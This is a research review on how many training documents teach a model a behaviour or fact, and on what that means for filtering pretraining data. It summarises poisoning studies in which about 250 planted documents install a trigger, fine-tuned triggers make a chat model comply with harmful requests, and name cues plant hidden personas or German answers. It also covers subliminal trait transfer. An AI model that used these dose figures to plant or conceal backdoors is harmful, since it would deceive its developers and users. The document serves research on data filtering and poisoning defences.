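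## How few documents can teach a behaviour

A few hundred short documents were enough to teach a model an invented fact. A developer may also want a filter to stop a model learning behaviours, such as writing abuse or obeying a hidden command. The number of documents needed to teach a behaviour may stay the same however much other text the model reads, or it may grow in proportion to the corpus, in which case a larger corpus dilutes whatever the filter missed.

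These two positions are the ends of a scale. Suppose the number of documents that a model needs grows with the corpus as

documents needed = c × (corpus size)^γ

where c depends on the behaviour. If γ is 0, only the count matters. If γ is 1, only the share matters, because a corpus ten times as large takes ten times as many documents. A filter with fixed recall misses documents in proportion to the corpus, so it keeps pace only if γ is 1.

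### Planted triggers

Early estimates gave the share of pretraining data an attacker would need to control. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that 0.1% was enough to plant specific behaviours, and 0.001% was enough for the simplest one, in which a trigger phrase makes the model write nonsense. The researchers trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so a given share was always the same amount of text, and the experiment could not separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number of documents.

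*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* repeated the nonsense-trigger experiment while varying model size, the amount of training text and the number of planted documents. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the corpus. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text. They ran every condition three times, for a total of 72 models.

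The trigger failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a 22-fold difference. Since the number needed was between 100 and 250 at every size, it varied by at most a factor of 2.5 while the corpus grew 22-fold, so γ was at most 0.3 and may well have been zero. Even at 0.3, a corpus ten times as large would need only twice as many documents.

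This limit applies when models and corpora grow together, as they usually do. A larger model may learn more from each document, which would hide some of the dilution. The runs with half and double the usual text avoid this problem because they hold model size fixed. The number of documents decided the outcome in those runs too, but they cover only a fourfold range of corpus size.

The researchers could vary the amount of clean text much more in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model on 1,000 to 100,000 examples, some of which taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The formula they fitted to the results implies that the trigger worked half the time after about 17 planted examples in a set of 1,000 and about 20 in a set of 100,000. They warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

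The number needed also depends on the training settings. In another fine-tuning experiment, it rose from 20 to 90 examples as the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Planted documents also had less effect when many fell into the same batch. The researchers suspect the model needs a certain number of separate steps on the planted text. Residual text is usually spread thinly through a corpus, so each document that a filter misses probably has close to its full effect.

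### When clean text weakens the lesson and when it strengthens it

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found in *Hubble* that dilution does reduce another kind of learning, memorisation. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into a corpus, with up to 256 copies of each, and trained models on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus memorised less on nearly all of their tests. Because the model size was the same, γ must be above zero for this kind of learning.

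Wei and colleagues conclude that a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus is what matters. That would make γ equal to 1, but their result doesn't establish this. They found weaker memory in the larger corpus, which we would also expect if γ were 0.5. To show that γ is 1, they would have to show that a corpus five times as large needs five times as many copies.

Forgetting is a likely reason the two studies differ. In a corpus five times as large, the copies are five times as far apart, and the model can forget what it learned while it trains on the text between them. When Wei and colleagues inserted the copies only during the first quarter of training, their 1-billion-parameter model did not remember them at the end. Forgetting presumably affects a rare trigger phrase less, because almost nothing else in the corpus teaches the model what should follow it. Further training on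 clean text did weaken the planted triggers, but slowly.

Clean text can even strengthen what the planted examples teach. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) started with 5,000 lists of numbers that a language model wrote while instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every prompt for them included the name Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the instruction, for prompts with other names or no name. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

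The researchers' explanation is that each planted example has two features that could account for the German, the number task and the name. With no other examples for comparison, the model learns to associate German mostly with the task, so German doesn't appear in conversation. The clean lists involve the same task without the hidden influence of German, which leaves the name as the explanation. When they removed the name from the planted examples, the effect disappeared.

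The experiment suggests that a developer can't judge how harmful residual text is by training a model on that text alone, because an ordinary corpus contains a great deal of text that could provide the contrast. However, the experiment used fine-tuning and thousands of planted examples, so it doesn't model what a pretraining filter leaves behind.

### From one trigger to a whole subject

For filtering, the most important lesson of the trigger experiments is that clean text gives little protection against the documents that survive the filter when it is mostly unrelated to what they teach. This might be true of a fact about an obscure compound, since few other documents mention it. Adding more text to the corpus probably won't stop a model from learning such facts.

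The figure of 250 documents does not apply to documents that a filter misses. All 250 taught the same link between a phrase and a kind of output, whereas 250 missed documents about virology would cover many different facts.

A dangerous task is also likely to require many facts at once. If it requires ten, and the model can recall each one with probability p, independently of the others, then it can recall all ten with probability p^10. In the earlier planting experiment, accuracy on four-choice questions was about 96% near 1,000 exposures, and the formula fitted to that curve gave 85% at 300 exposures and 75% at 100. If we use these figures for p, the probability of recalling all ten facts would be 66% at 1,000 exposures, 20% at 300 and 6% at 100. Cutting the exposures from 1,000 to 100 would therefore reduce the model's accuracy on single facts by about a fifth, but its chance of doing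 the task by about nine tenths.

This calculation is crude because the accuracies include lucky guesses, the facts in a real procedure are not independent, and a user can look up a missing one. Even so, it illustrates how a filter could remove a capability while the model still knew most of the separate facts, and why the dose-response curve for a capability could be much steeper than the one for facts.

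The test-question results in Wei and colleagues' study are some evidence that a few documents teach specific items before they teach a skill. On three of the tests, a single copy of each question made models trained on 100 billion tokens more accurate on those questions. But the models did no better on questions they had not seen, apart from small gains on two tests, and they did worse on one test.

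The trigger result has two other limits. Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the study, describes the planted behaviours as simple and low-stakes, and considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The behaviours were also easy to undo. In one test, a trigger that switched the model into German worked less than 30% of the time after training on about 100 corrective examples. Filtering is meant for knowledge that later training can only suppress, so developers have less reason to filter when later training removes a behaviour this easily.

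### Toxic text and a curve that turns

A general tendency has no trigger, and text throughout the corpus can affect it. Toxicity is the most studied example, and experimenters usually measure the amount of toxic text as a share of the corpus.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reported that filtering out toxic text made models write less of it but also made them worse at recognising it. Fine-tuning reduced these effects but did not eliminate them.

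In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how the amount of toxic text in the training data affects later attempts to correct the model. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of filtered web text and added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. The 4chan posts made up 0% to 25% of the training data, in steps of five percentage points.

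Before any steering, training on more toxic text generally made the models more toxic. On a set of prompts about minority groups, the output scored 41.4 out of 100 for toxicity with no 4chan text in the training data and 49.5 with 10%. Li and colleagues then steered the models by shifting their internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as they wrote. The steered models became less toxic as the proportion of 4chan text rose to 10%. Above 10%, toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the steered model trained without 4chan text.

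Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so a fair comparison should use models with a similar loss on that text. Strong steering reduced the clean model's toxicity to 19.8, with a loss of 2.88 on ordinary text. Medium steering reduced the 10% model's toxicity to 8.2, with a loss of 2.85. The advantage of the toxic text was therefore not simply a result of heavier steering.

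The curve also turned when Li and colleagues corrected the models by further training. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. These are the toxicity scores on the same prompts:

| Proportion of 4chan text | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 38.86 |
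| 5% | 38.40 | 33.91 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 27.45 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 26.88 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 29.34 |

The lowest point is at 15% here, but on a second set of prompts it was at 10% for both methods. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores in the table stayed within two points of each other, so the dose mattered much less than it did after preference training.

Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough toxic text to represent toxicity separately from other concepts. Otherwise the representations overlap, and suppressing toxicity damages the other concepts too. They found such overlap in a tiny artificial model, where it shrank as they added examples of a rare pattern. In a separate test, adversarial prompts succeeded against the strongly steered models 46% of the time without 4chan text and 38.5% of the time with 10% 4chan text. With 200 prompts, that gap is only about one and a half standard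 errors, so it could be due to chance.

These curves are of little use for predicting the effect of the amounts of text that a filter leaves behind. The smallest dose above zero, 5%, is roughly a billion tokens, over 2,000 times as much as the 250 planted documents contained. The corpus at the zero point was also filtered, and it includes whatever the filter missed. A developer therefore can't use the results to decide whether raising a toxicity filter's recall from 98% to 99.9% would help or hurt. The results also can't separate the effect of the number of 4chan documents from the effect of their share of the corpus, because adding 4chan text to a fixed amount of clean text raises both.

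*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* examines smaller changes in an even broader effect, the general quality of a model's predictions. The researchers trained pairs of models with and without corrupted tokens, and compared their perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

damage = C × (corrupted share)^a

The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. The researchers prove that a would normally be 2 if training responded smoothly to contamination, so cutting the share tenfold would cut the damage a hundredfold. A lower exponent means small amounts of bad text do relatively more harm. With an illustrative exponent of 0.5, the same cut would reduce the damage only about threefold. In either case the damage shrinks gradually, with no critical number of documents. But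 each pair of models had the same token budget, so halving the share also halved the count.

### Knowledge and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues speculated, based on Li and colleagues' results, that filtering suppresses precise knowledge but may not suppress tendencies. They also tested models from another group that had filtered out harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones, and attackers could still manipulate them by putting a few examples in the prompt.

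Li and colleagues' models scored 41.4 for toxicity when trained without any 4chan text, and the image generators in *No Safe Dose* still produced unsafe images when trained on none. The remaining tendency toward toxic or unsafe output must have come from somewhere else, such as ordinary text about conflict or the way a model continues a hostile prompt.

Other evidence suggests that pretraining text does affect models' tendencies. Li and colleagues' models were less toxic before correction when 4chan posts were left out of their training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding synthetic text about misaligned AI systems made language models less aligned, while adding text about well-behaved ones made them more aligned. The models given text about well-behaved systems became slightly more misaligned after later safety training. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch, because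 the safety training mostly covered misuse while the pretraining text covered risks such as deception. They added text instead of filtering it, so their results don't measure how much a filter would achieve.

Clarke and colleagues found that a few hundred narrow examples can produce a broad tendency. They fine-tuned models on 600 requests for the name of a bird, each mentioning the name Michael and answered with a bird name no longer in use. After they added 20,000 requests that mentioned other people's names and were answered with current bird names, one model adopted a nineteenth-century persona in 77% of its answers to general questions that mentioned Michael. In a control run with the same total number of examples but only 100 of the old bird names, the figure was under 8%.

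Whether a filter can remove something may depend more on how many sources teach it than on whether it is knowledge or a tendency. A laboratory protocol appears in few documents, so removing them removes the knowledge, while rudeness appears almost everywhere. If this is right, a filter would fail to remove knowledge that a model can infer from an ordinary textbook, such as a biological fact, but should remove a tendency that depends on a small set of unusual examples, such as the nineteenth-century persona. Nobody has tested either prediction in pretraining.

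### Separating count from share

Measuring γ requires varying the number of target documents, the corpus size and the model size independently. Wei and colleagues came close, but they used only two corpus sizes. A better test would fix the model size, enlarge the corpus twentyfold in several steps, and find the number of documents needed at each step. Testing only 100, 250 and 500 documents is too coarse for this. With counts about 20% apart, the experiment could measure γ to within about 0.06, ignoring random variation between training runs.

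The experimenters should repeat the test for a triggered response, a fact about an obscure subject, a task that combines several facts, and a general tendency such as toxicity. If forgetting explains the conflicting results, γ should be close to zero for the triggered response and higher for any behaviour that much of the corpus also affects.

Experiments on the tendency should use doses from a few hundred documents up to 5%, where Li and colleagues' curve begins, and take measurements before and after safety training. Some documents should be ones a real filter missed, because planted text may be easier to learn from. If the benefit of toxic text appears only above 1% or so, a developer could tighten a toxicity filter without making the model much harder to correct, since the filter would already have removed nearly all of that benefit. If it appears at much lower doses, even a moderately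 strict filter could interfere with safety training.

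## Documents about a subject compared with passing mentions of it

Nearly all the planted text in the experiments above was in documents written to teach one thing. A document filter also leaves behind passing mentions, such as a sentence about food poisoning in an article on farming. If a model can learn a subject from passing mentions alone, a filter could remove every document about it and still fail to keep the model from learning it.

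The closest evidence comes from foreign languages. Developers often remove foreign-language pages from English corpora, and software can recognise a language from a short stretch of text, so researchers can count how much foreign text remains. But learning to read French is learning a skill, which is different from learning virology or facts about AI, so these results apply to other subjects only by analogy.

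### French in an English corpus

The best-known case is GPT-2, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Radford, Wu and colleagues deliberately removed non-English pages, but a language detector still found about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining text (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). That is 0.025% of the corpus, but still well over a million words.

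They then gave GPT-2 a few example pairs of English and French sentences and asked it to translate new ones. They scored the results with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation. GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French into English, when the best system trained without translated examples scored 33.5. It scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent.

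Some of the French in the corpus came with an explanation. In one English article, a speaker says he hates the word "perfume" and finds the French "parfum" somewhat better. A model can learn a lot from a mention like this for its length, because the surrounding English gives the meaning.

GPT-2 is weaker evidence for learning from fragments than it first appears. Radford and colleagues did not train a second model without the French text, so we don't know how much of GPT-2's French ability came from it. The 10 megabytes of French could include whole pages that the filter missed, which would be dedicated documents. French and English also share many words, so some of the ability could come from training on English.

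Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, looked for foreign text in several corpora that developers had treated as English. They ran a language classifier over individual lines and estimated how much non-English text each model had trained on:

| Model | Non-English tokens in its corpus | Share of the corpus |
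|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.3 million | about 0.05% |
| RoBERTa | 222 million | 0.78% |
| T5 | 406 million | 0.22% |

T5's corpus included only pages that a classifier had identified as English, but it still contained hundreds of millions of non-English tokens. Blevins and Zettlemoyer doubt that anyone can train a truly monolingual model on a corpus of that size.

Researchers tested the models in about 50 languages, partly by training a simple classifier on each model's internal values to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the larger version of RoBERTa, accuracy in a language correlated at 0.67 with the amount of that language's text in the model's corpus, but only at about 0.3 with the language's similarity to English.

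RoBERTa also did much better than T5, although T5's corpus contained nearly twice as many foreign tokens. This could fit the idea that the share of target text matters more than the number of tokens. But T5 replaces many unfamiliar characters with a placeholder, which would hurt it in languages with other alphabets, so the comparison is inconclusive.

Most of the foreign lines that Blevins and Zettlemoyer read by hand contained no English, so the contamination was mostly whole lines of foreign text rather than foreign phrases inside English sentences. They did not retrain any model on cleaner text, so their results are correlations.

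### What happens when researchers remove the foreign text

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, retrained models. They also studied the training corpus of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model, by cutting it into passages of up to 2,048 tokens. Only 1.4% of the passages mixed English with another language, and only 0.34% contained a sentence together with its translation. Because the corpus had 780 billion tokens, these passages still held more than 30 million translated pairs.

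They then trained smaller models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on samples of this corpus. First they removed passages containing translations, then all other mixed-language passages, and finally all remaining foreign text. Each time, they replaced the removed text with other text to keep the total amount the same. The table gives the average scores for French, German, Spanish and Italian. The scores for translation out of English use chrF, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters, and the models saw five worked examples first.

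| Text removed | 1 billion, into English (BLEU) | 8 billion, into English (BLEU) | 1 billion, out of English (chrF) | 8 billion, out of English (chrF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 24.0 | 30.9 | 47.7 |
| Translations | 5.1 | 22.2 | 18.7 | 44.7 |
| All mixed-language text | 3.9 | 22.4 | 15.8 | 40.7 |
| All foreign text | 1.1 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 25.8 |

The last row is the closest published test of learning from fragments. The detector counted a passage as mixed only if it found a long enough run of tokens in each language, so the "English" corpus still contained shorter foreign phrases and some passages it had misidentified. With only these remnants to learn from, the 8-billion-parameter model kept about 70% of its score for translating into English, while the smaller model kept almost none.

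The larger model's remaining ability was limited to languages written in the Latin alphabet. Briakou and colleagues suggest that it made better use of both the leftover foreign text and the similarities between languages. Those similarities could help even if the filter left no foreign text. The model also lost nearly half its score when translating out of English. Its ability to write these languages was probably poorer than the score of 25.8 suggests, because chrF gives some credit for characters that two languages share. A filter for a scientific subject faces a similar difficulty, because a model that has read ordinary biology may make sense of some virology without having read any.

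Translations made up only 0.5% of the training examples, but removing them caused most of the smaller model's loss in translation quality. Removing the other mixed-language text, which was more plentiful, lowered its score by only another 1.2 BLEU points. Briakou and colleagues read 100 passages that their software had flagged as mixed English and French. Of these, 55 contained only foreign names and references, unrelated text on the same page, or a conversation that switched languages. Another 20 contained translations, 20 contained related content in both languages, and the other five were detection errors. Counting target tokens would therefore exaggerate how much a model can learn from these fragments, much as counting co-occurring names exaggerates exposures to a fact.

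Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, found a similar pattern. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on English and one other language in equal amounts, and removed the roughly 2% of documents that contained both. About 14% of the removed documents were translations. Another 72% combined the languages without translating, which includes articles that quote a foreign phrase. The average BLEU score across six translation directions was 22.3 with all the documents and 10.3 without them. Putting back the translations raised it to 21.2, while putting back the other mixed documents raised it only to 13.8. (These averages come from the individual scores in the paper, whose stated averages are slightly lower for the last three.)

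The second kind of document was about five times as common but restored only a third as much of the lost ability. A fragment seems to teach far more when it states the relationship a model needs to learn than when it merely contains the right words. But these models were also trained on plenty of text in each language separately, so the experiment tests how they learned to connect the two languages, not whether fragments alone can teach a language.

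The evidence on mixed-language text conflicts. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose from 40.5 to 66.0, and its benchmark scores fell by about five points, when researchers replaced all the documents in its training corpus that mix languages. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, if that experiment also counted translations as mixed text.

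Gaber and colleagues deliberately mixed the two languages in some training documents by replacing words with their equivalents in the other language. This barely helped the model answer questions in one language about facts it had read in the other. An exposure to a fact in the other language helped 2.2% as much as one in the language of the question, compared with 0.9% without the replacements.

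### Why a document filter leaves fragments

A document filter keeps or discards each document whole. A 20-token sentence on the target domain makes up less than 2% of a 1,200-token document, so the filter will usually keep the document.

Medicine gives a rough idea of how much text remains in passing mentions. Rathi and Radford found that about 40% of documents contain some medical text, but no more than a tenth of their tokens are medical. If we assume for illustration that these documents are 3% medical on average, their passing mentions would make up 1.2% of the corpus. If about 9% of the corpus is medical, as the earlier estimates suggest, a filter that removed all documents more than a tenth medical would still leave about an eighth of the medical tokens. Their share of the corpus would be nearly 50 times that of French in GPT-2's corpus. The classifier mislabeled some of these tokens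 as medical, and a rarer subject such as weapons design should have far fewer passing mentions.

Passing mentions also differ from dedicated documents in what they cover. A news story may mention that botulism comes from contaminated food, but it is unlikely to explain how to grow the bacteria. Passing mentions probably repeat a subject's best-known facts many times and leave out its procedures. If so, they could raise a model's score on general questions without giving it much dangerous ability.

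An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if a training example had counted for slightly more or less. Rathi and Radford cite Grosse and colleagues (2023), who estimated influence for individual tokens and found that it could vary a great deal within one document. A few sentences may therefore account for much of what a model learns from a document, and the model might learn almost as much from the same sentences in an article about something else. This is one reason Rathi and Radford filter tokens rather than whole documents, which removes passing mentions with less harm to the retained domain.

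Influence estimates are approximations, and they describe a model already trained on the full corpus. A sentence with a large influence on that model might have little effect on one trained without any documents dedicated to the sentence's subject.

### Hints that never state the fact

A model might also work out a fact that no document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this with five tasks. In one, researchers fine-tuned a language model on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and use this to answer further questions, although no training document had named it. It needed no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. Models trained only on individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could define the function and compute its inverse.

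The experiment supports the worry that a model could learn something dangerous from harmless text that a filter correctly kept. But this kind of learning was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex structures.

The set-up made the task easier in two ways. The fine-tuning text consisted of hints, whereas hints in a web corpus are scattered among billions of unrelated sentences. The model had also already learned about Paris, including its location, so it only had to match the distances to a known city. A model trained without text about a subject has no such knowledge.

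This suggests that a model can more easily infer what a narrow filter removes than what a broad one removes. If a developer removes one step of a laboratory method but leaves the surrounding science in the corpus, the model has the information it needs to infer the missing step. If the developer removes the whole field, the model must infer far more with less information. The coin and function examples show that a model can also infer something it could not have stored beforehand, but both involve simple patterns in terms the model already understood.

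In a different experiment, Gaber and colleagues found that pretraining can fail to make an apparently easy connection. They trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that they had no tokens in common. Training on a fact in one copy did not improve a model's answers in the other. The measured benefit was −2.6% of a normal exposure for a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5% for one with 7 billion, both effectively zero.

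The models had learned similar internal structures for the two copies, and the researchers could largely line them up with a simple mathematical transformation. The information needed to connect the copies was there, but the models didn't learn to connect them during training. Matching two vocabularies is an unusual kind of inference, and models may still make other kinds, but the result suggests that we can't assume a model will infer everything its training text implies.

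### Signals that no reader could flag

Some training text carries information that neither a person nor a topic classifier could detect. For example, Clarke and colleagues taught a model to answer in German by training it on lists of numbers that contained no German.

This effect is known as subliminal learning, after *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025). A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, generated unrelated data such as sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on the data picked up the trait, even after the researchers had filtered out anything that referred to it. The trait generally did not transfer when the teacher and student came from different starting models.

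That condition greatly limits how far the effect applies to web text. When two models start with the same parameters, training one to imitate the other's output tends to move its parameters in the direction the other's have moved, including those responsible for unrelated traits. People wrote most of the text on the web, and the rest comes from many different models. A model that begins pretraining from new random parameters does not share a starting point with any of them.

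The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on text generated by another version of the same model. A developer who filters a subject out of pretraining and then generates fine-tuning data with an unfiltered model would usually avoid this risk, because the two models would have started with different parameters or become very different during training. The main experiments tested traits and preferences, so they don't show that a sequence of numbers could teach technical knowledge.

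### The missing experiment

None of the language studies separates the amount of target text from how it is spread across documents, because removing translations or foreign pages changes both. A direct test would keep the target tokens the same and vary only the documents around them.

Gaber and colleagues' invented facts would suit this well. An experimenter could write 100 sentences of about 20 tokens for each of their 2,048 facts, which makes about 4.1 million tokens, and place the same sentences in the corpus in three ways:

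- as dedicated documents of 1,200 tokens, which would take about 3,400 documents
- as passages of 200 tokens inside about 20,500 ordinary documents
- as single sentences inside about 205,000 ordinary documents

The ordinary text should be the same in all three corpora, so that any difference between the models comes from the placement. Some sentences should go into documents on related topics and others into documents on unrelated ones, because a model may learn more from a mention that fits its surroundings.

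It isn't obvious which placement would teach a model the most. Dedicated documents put related facts side by side, which may help the model combine them. But when a document states a fact several times, the model can predict the later statements by copying the earlier ones, so the repeats do less to make it store the fact. Scattered sentences also reach the model in many separate training steps, and planted triggers worked better when spread out this way. The tests should therefore cover single facts and tasks that combine several.

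A fourth corpus could contain only hints. For Arqous, an invented spice made from celery stalks, the documents might mention that shops ran out of it because of a poor celery harvest, but not state what it is made from. Comparing this corpus with the others would show how much a model infers during pretraining from text that no filter would remove.

The most useful result would be the value of a passing mention relative to an exposure in a dedicated document. If 100 passing mentions taught as much as 20 dedicated exposures, the relative value would be 0.2. A developer could then compare the two kinds of residual text:

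effective residual tokens = tokens in missed dedicated documents + v × tokens in passing mentions

where v is the relative value. The earlier filter with 98% recall left 80,000 dedicated documents, or about 96 million tokens. Suppose that another 5% of the corpus's 400 million documents each contain one 20-token mention, which adds 400 million tokens. If v is 1, the passing mentions matter about four times as much as the missed documents, and improving recall on dedicated documents would achieve little. If v is 0.05, they count as only 20 million tokens, and better recall would help a great deal at first. But at 99.9% recall the missed documents would contain only 4.8 million tokens, and even at this low value the passing mentions would then be the larger problem.

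## Whether larger models make residual text matter more

Large and small models may learn different amounts from the passing mentions and missed documents that remain after filtering. Rathi and Radford found that filtering set larger models back further on medicine than smaller ones. Yet larger models seem to need fewer co-occurrences to learn a fact, and about the same number of planted documents to learn a hidden trigger, regardless of corpus size. These last two results suggest that residual text should become more of a problem with scale.

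### What a slowdown means in model sizes

Rathi and Radford found that the compute slowdown on medical text rose with model size for both document and token filters. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and at the largest size the slowdown was about 30× for document filtering and over 7,000× for token removal.

We can convert these figures into model sizes. Because compute in these runs grew roughly with the square of the parameter count, a filtered model with N parameters has the same medical loss as an unfiltered model of

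equivalent size = N ÷ √slowdown

The square root of 30 is about 5.5, so the document-filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the token-filtered model predicts it about as well as an unfiltered model with roughly 21 million parameters. The second estimate is much less certain because 21 million is below the size of the smallest model Rathi and Radford trained, while 330 million is within their range.

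Models trained with either filter scored near chance on medical exams, but this doesn't show that the filters removed almost everything. If a filter cut a model's medical knowledge to that of an unfiltered 330-million-parameter model, it should also score near chance, as small models do even without a filter. The exam scores are therefore compatible with a slowdown of 30. They also can't show how knowledge changes with size, because Rathi and Radford gave the exams only to their 1.8-billion-parameter models.

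### Why a filtered model can fall behind and still learn more

On logarithmic scales, medical loss falls along a roughly straight line as compute C grows. For unfiltered and filtered models, the lines are

unfiltered loss = A × C^(−b)

filtered loss = A′ × C^(−b′)

Rathi and Radford describe the filtered models as having the smaller exponent, so b′ is less than b and their loss falls more slowly. If we set the two losses equal and solve for the compute that the unfiltered model needs, we get

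slowdown = (A′ ÷ A)^(1/b) × C^(1 − b′/b)

The slowdown grows with compute whenever b′ is smaller than b. But if b′ is above zero, the filtered model's loss also keeps falling as compute increases. Filtering then becomes more effective relative to an unfiltered model, even though larger filtered models still acquire more medical knowledge.

The published figures give a rough lower limit on how much more residual text matters in larger models. Filtering presumably doesn't make a model better at medicine, so the smallest document-filtered model's equivalent size was at most its actual size, 61 million parameters. The largest had an equivalent size of 330 million. Equivalent size therefore rose at least fivefold while actual size rose thirtyfold, so it grew at least roughly as fast as the square root of actual size.

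If that growth continued at exactly the same rate, a document-filtered model with 18 billion parameters would know as much medicine as an unfiltered model with 1 billion, and one with 1.8 trillion would match an unfiltered model with 10 billion. The slowdowns would be 300 and 30,000, respectively. By slowdown alone, the filter would look a thousand times better at 1.8 trillion parameters than at 1.8 billion, even though the larger model would know far more medicine. These figures are only an illustration, because a trend extended a thousandfold in model size is unreliable.

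Token removal kept medical knowledge much lower. The largest model trained with it has an equivalent size smaller than the smallest model in the series, so the same reasoning gives no lower limit on how fast knowledge grew.

Larger filtered models were better at recognising medical text. Rathi and Radford trained a linear classifier on each model's internal values to separate medical tokens from others. Small token-filtered models did worse at this than unfiltered ones, but the gap closed as the models got larger. The filtered models still did poorly when the task was to tell neurology from infectious disease, so they could evidently recognise medical text without having learned much about its content.

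### Where the trend might turn

Rathi and Radford plot the inverse of the slowdown, which is the share of a filtered model's compute that an unfiltered model needs to match it. That share has so far fallen as models have grown. They warn that the curve could be U-shaped, with the share rising again once models are capable enough to learn from the few samples that a filter missed.

The table shows what different rates of growth in equivalent size would do to the slowdown.

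| Change in equivalent size when actual size grows tenfold | Change in slowdown | Knowledge of the target domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rises 100-fold | Stays the same |
| Grows about threefold | Rises about tenfold | Rises |
| Grows tenfold | None | Rises |
| Grows more than tenfold | Falls | Rises fastest |

The U-shaped curve appears only in the last row. A developer who waits for the slowdown to fall before worrying could therefore miss a long period when the model's knowledge was already growing.

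A simple calculation gives some idea of when the slowdown might stop rising. Suppose that a model learns a subject only from the target text it reads, and that equal amounts of reading produce equal knowledge. With a recall of r and a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a filtered model with N parameters reads as much target text as an unfiltered one with (1 − r) × N parameters. The slowdown would then be

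slowdown = 1 ÷ (1 − r)²

whatever the model's size. Small models may fall short of this figure because much of their loss on medical papers comes from grammar and ordinary vocabulary, which they can learn from any text. As models grow, more of the loss depends on medicine itself, and the slowdown should approach the figure. If larger models also learn more from each token of target text, it should eventually fall.

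Glarou and Jaggi's document classifier had a recall of 85% at its best F1, which gives a slowdown of 44. Rathi and Radford used a different document classifier, but if its recall was similar, their slowdown of 30 may already be close to its peak.

The calculation greatly underestimates the slowdown from token removal. If the token classifier's recall was near its F1 of 0.894, the slowdown should have been less than 100×, but it was over 7,000×. Some of the difference may come from extrapolating the unfiltered line below 61 million parameters. But the missed tokens also probably taught the model less than typical medical tokens would have, because some were mislabeled as medical and others were surrounded by blanked-out words that would have given them meaning. In models of this size, residual text from a token filter seems to matter less than its quantity suggests.

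Fine-tuning results hint that larger models learn the target domain more efficiently. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger filtered models needed less medical fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining compute, to catch up with unfiltered ones. But pretraining compute rose almost 900-fold across the series, so the absolute amount of fine-tuning text could still have risen.

The translation experiments by Briakou and colleagues suggest more clearly that filtering becomes less effective as models grow. Removing foreign text eliminated nearly all of their 1-billion-parameter model's ability to translate into English, but their 8-billion-parameter model kept most of its ability. The difference was large even when each model was compared with an unfiltered one of the same size, though similarities between languages may account for part of it.

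O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered models scored around chance on the biology cloze test at 6.9 billion parameters. If larger models do learn biology from text that gets past the filter, the effect was not yet visible at that size. O'Brien and colleagues trained only one size of model, so their results can't show a trend. The trigger experiments went up to 13 billion parameters, but they used planted documents instead of a filtered corpus.

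Scale may also make the filter worse. Rathi and Radford took their labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training. A developer building one of the most capable models in the world has no such labeller. The labeller may miss the significance of a passage that the new model could learn from, and that passage would stay in the corpus.

### Filtering a model with trillions of parameters

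Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried removing one subject from the later training of a much larger model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026, has about 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active at a time, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot planned to release the weights, which would let anyone run and modify the model, and wanted to limit its usefulness for hacking.

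The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company found cyber-related material in its mid-training corpora and its reinforcement learning environments. Mid-training is further training on selected text after the main pretraining run, and in reinforcement learning a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Moonshot removed this material and kept general coding.

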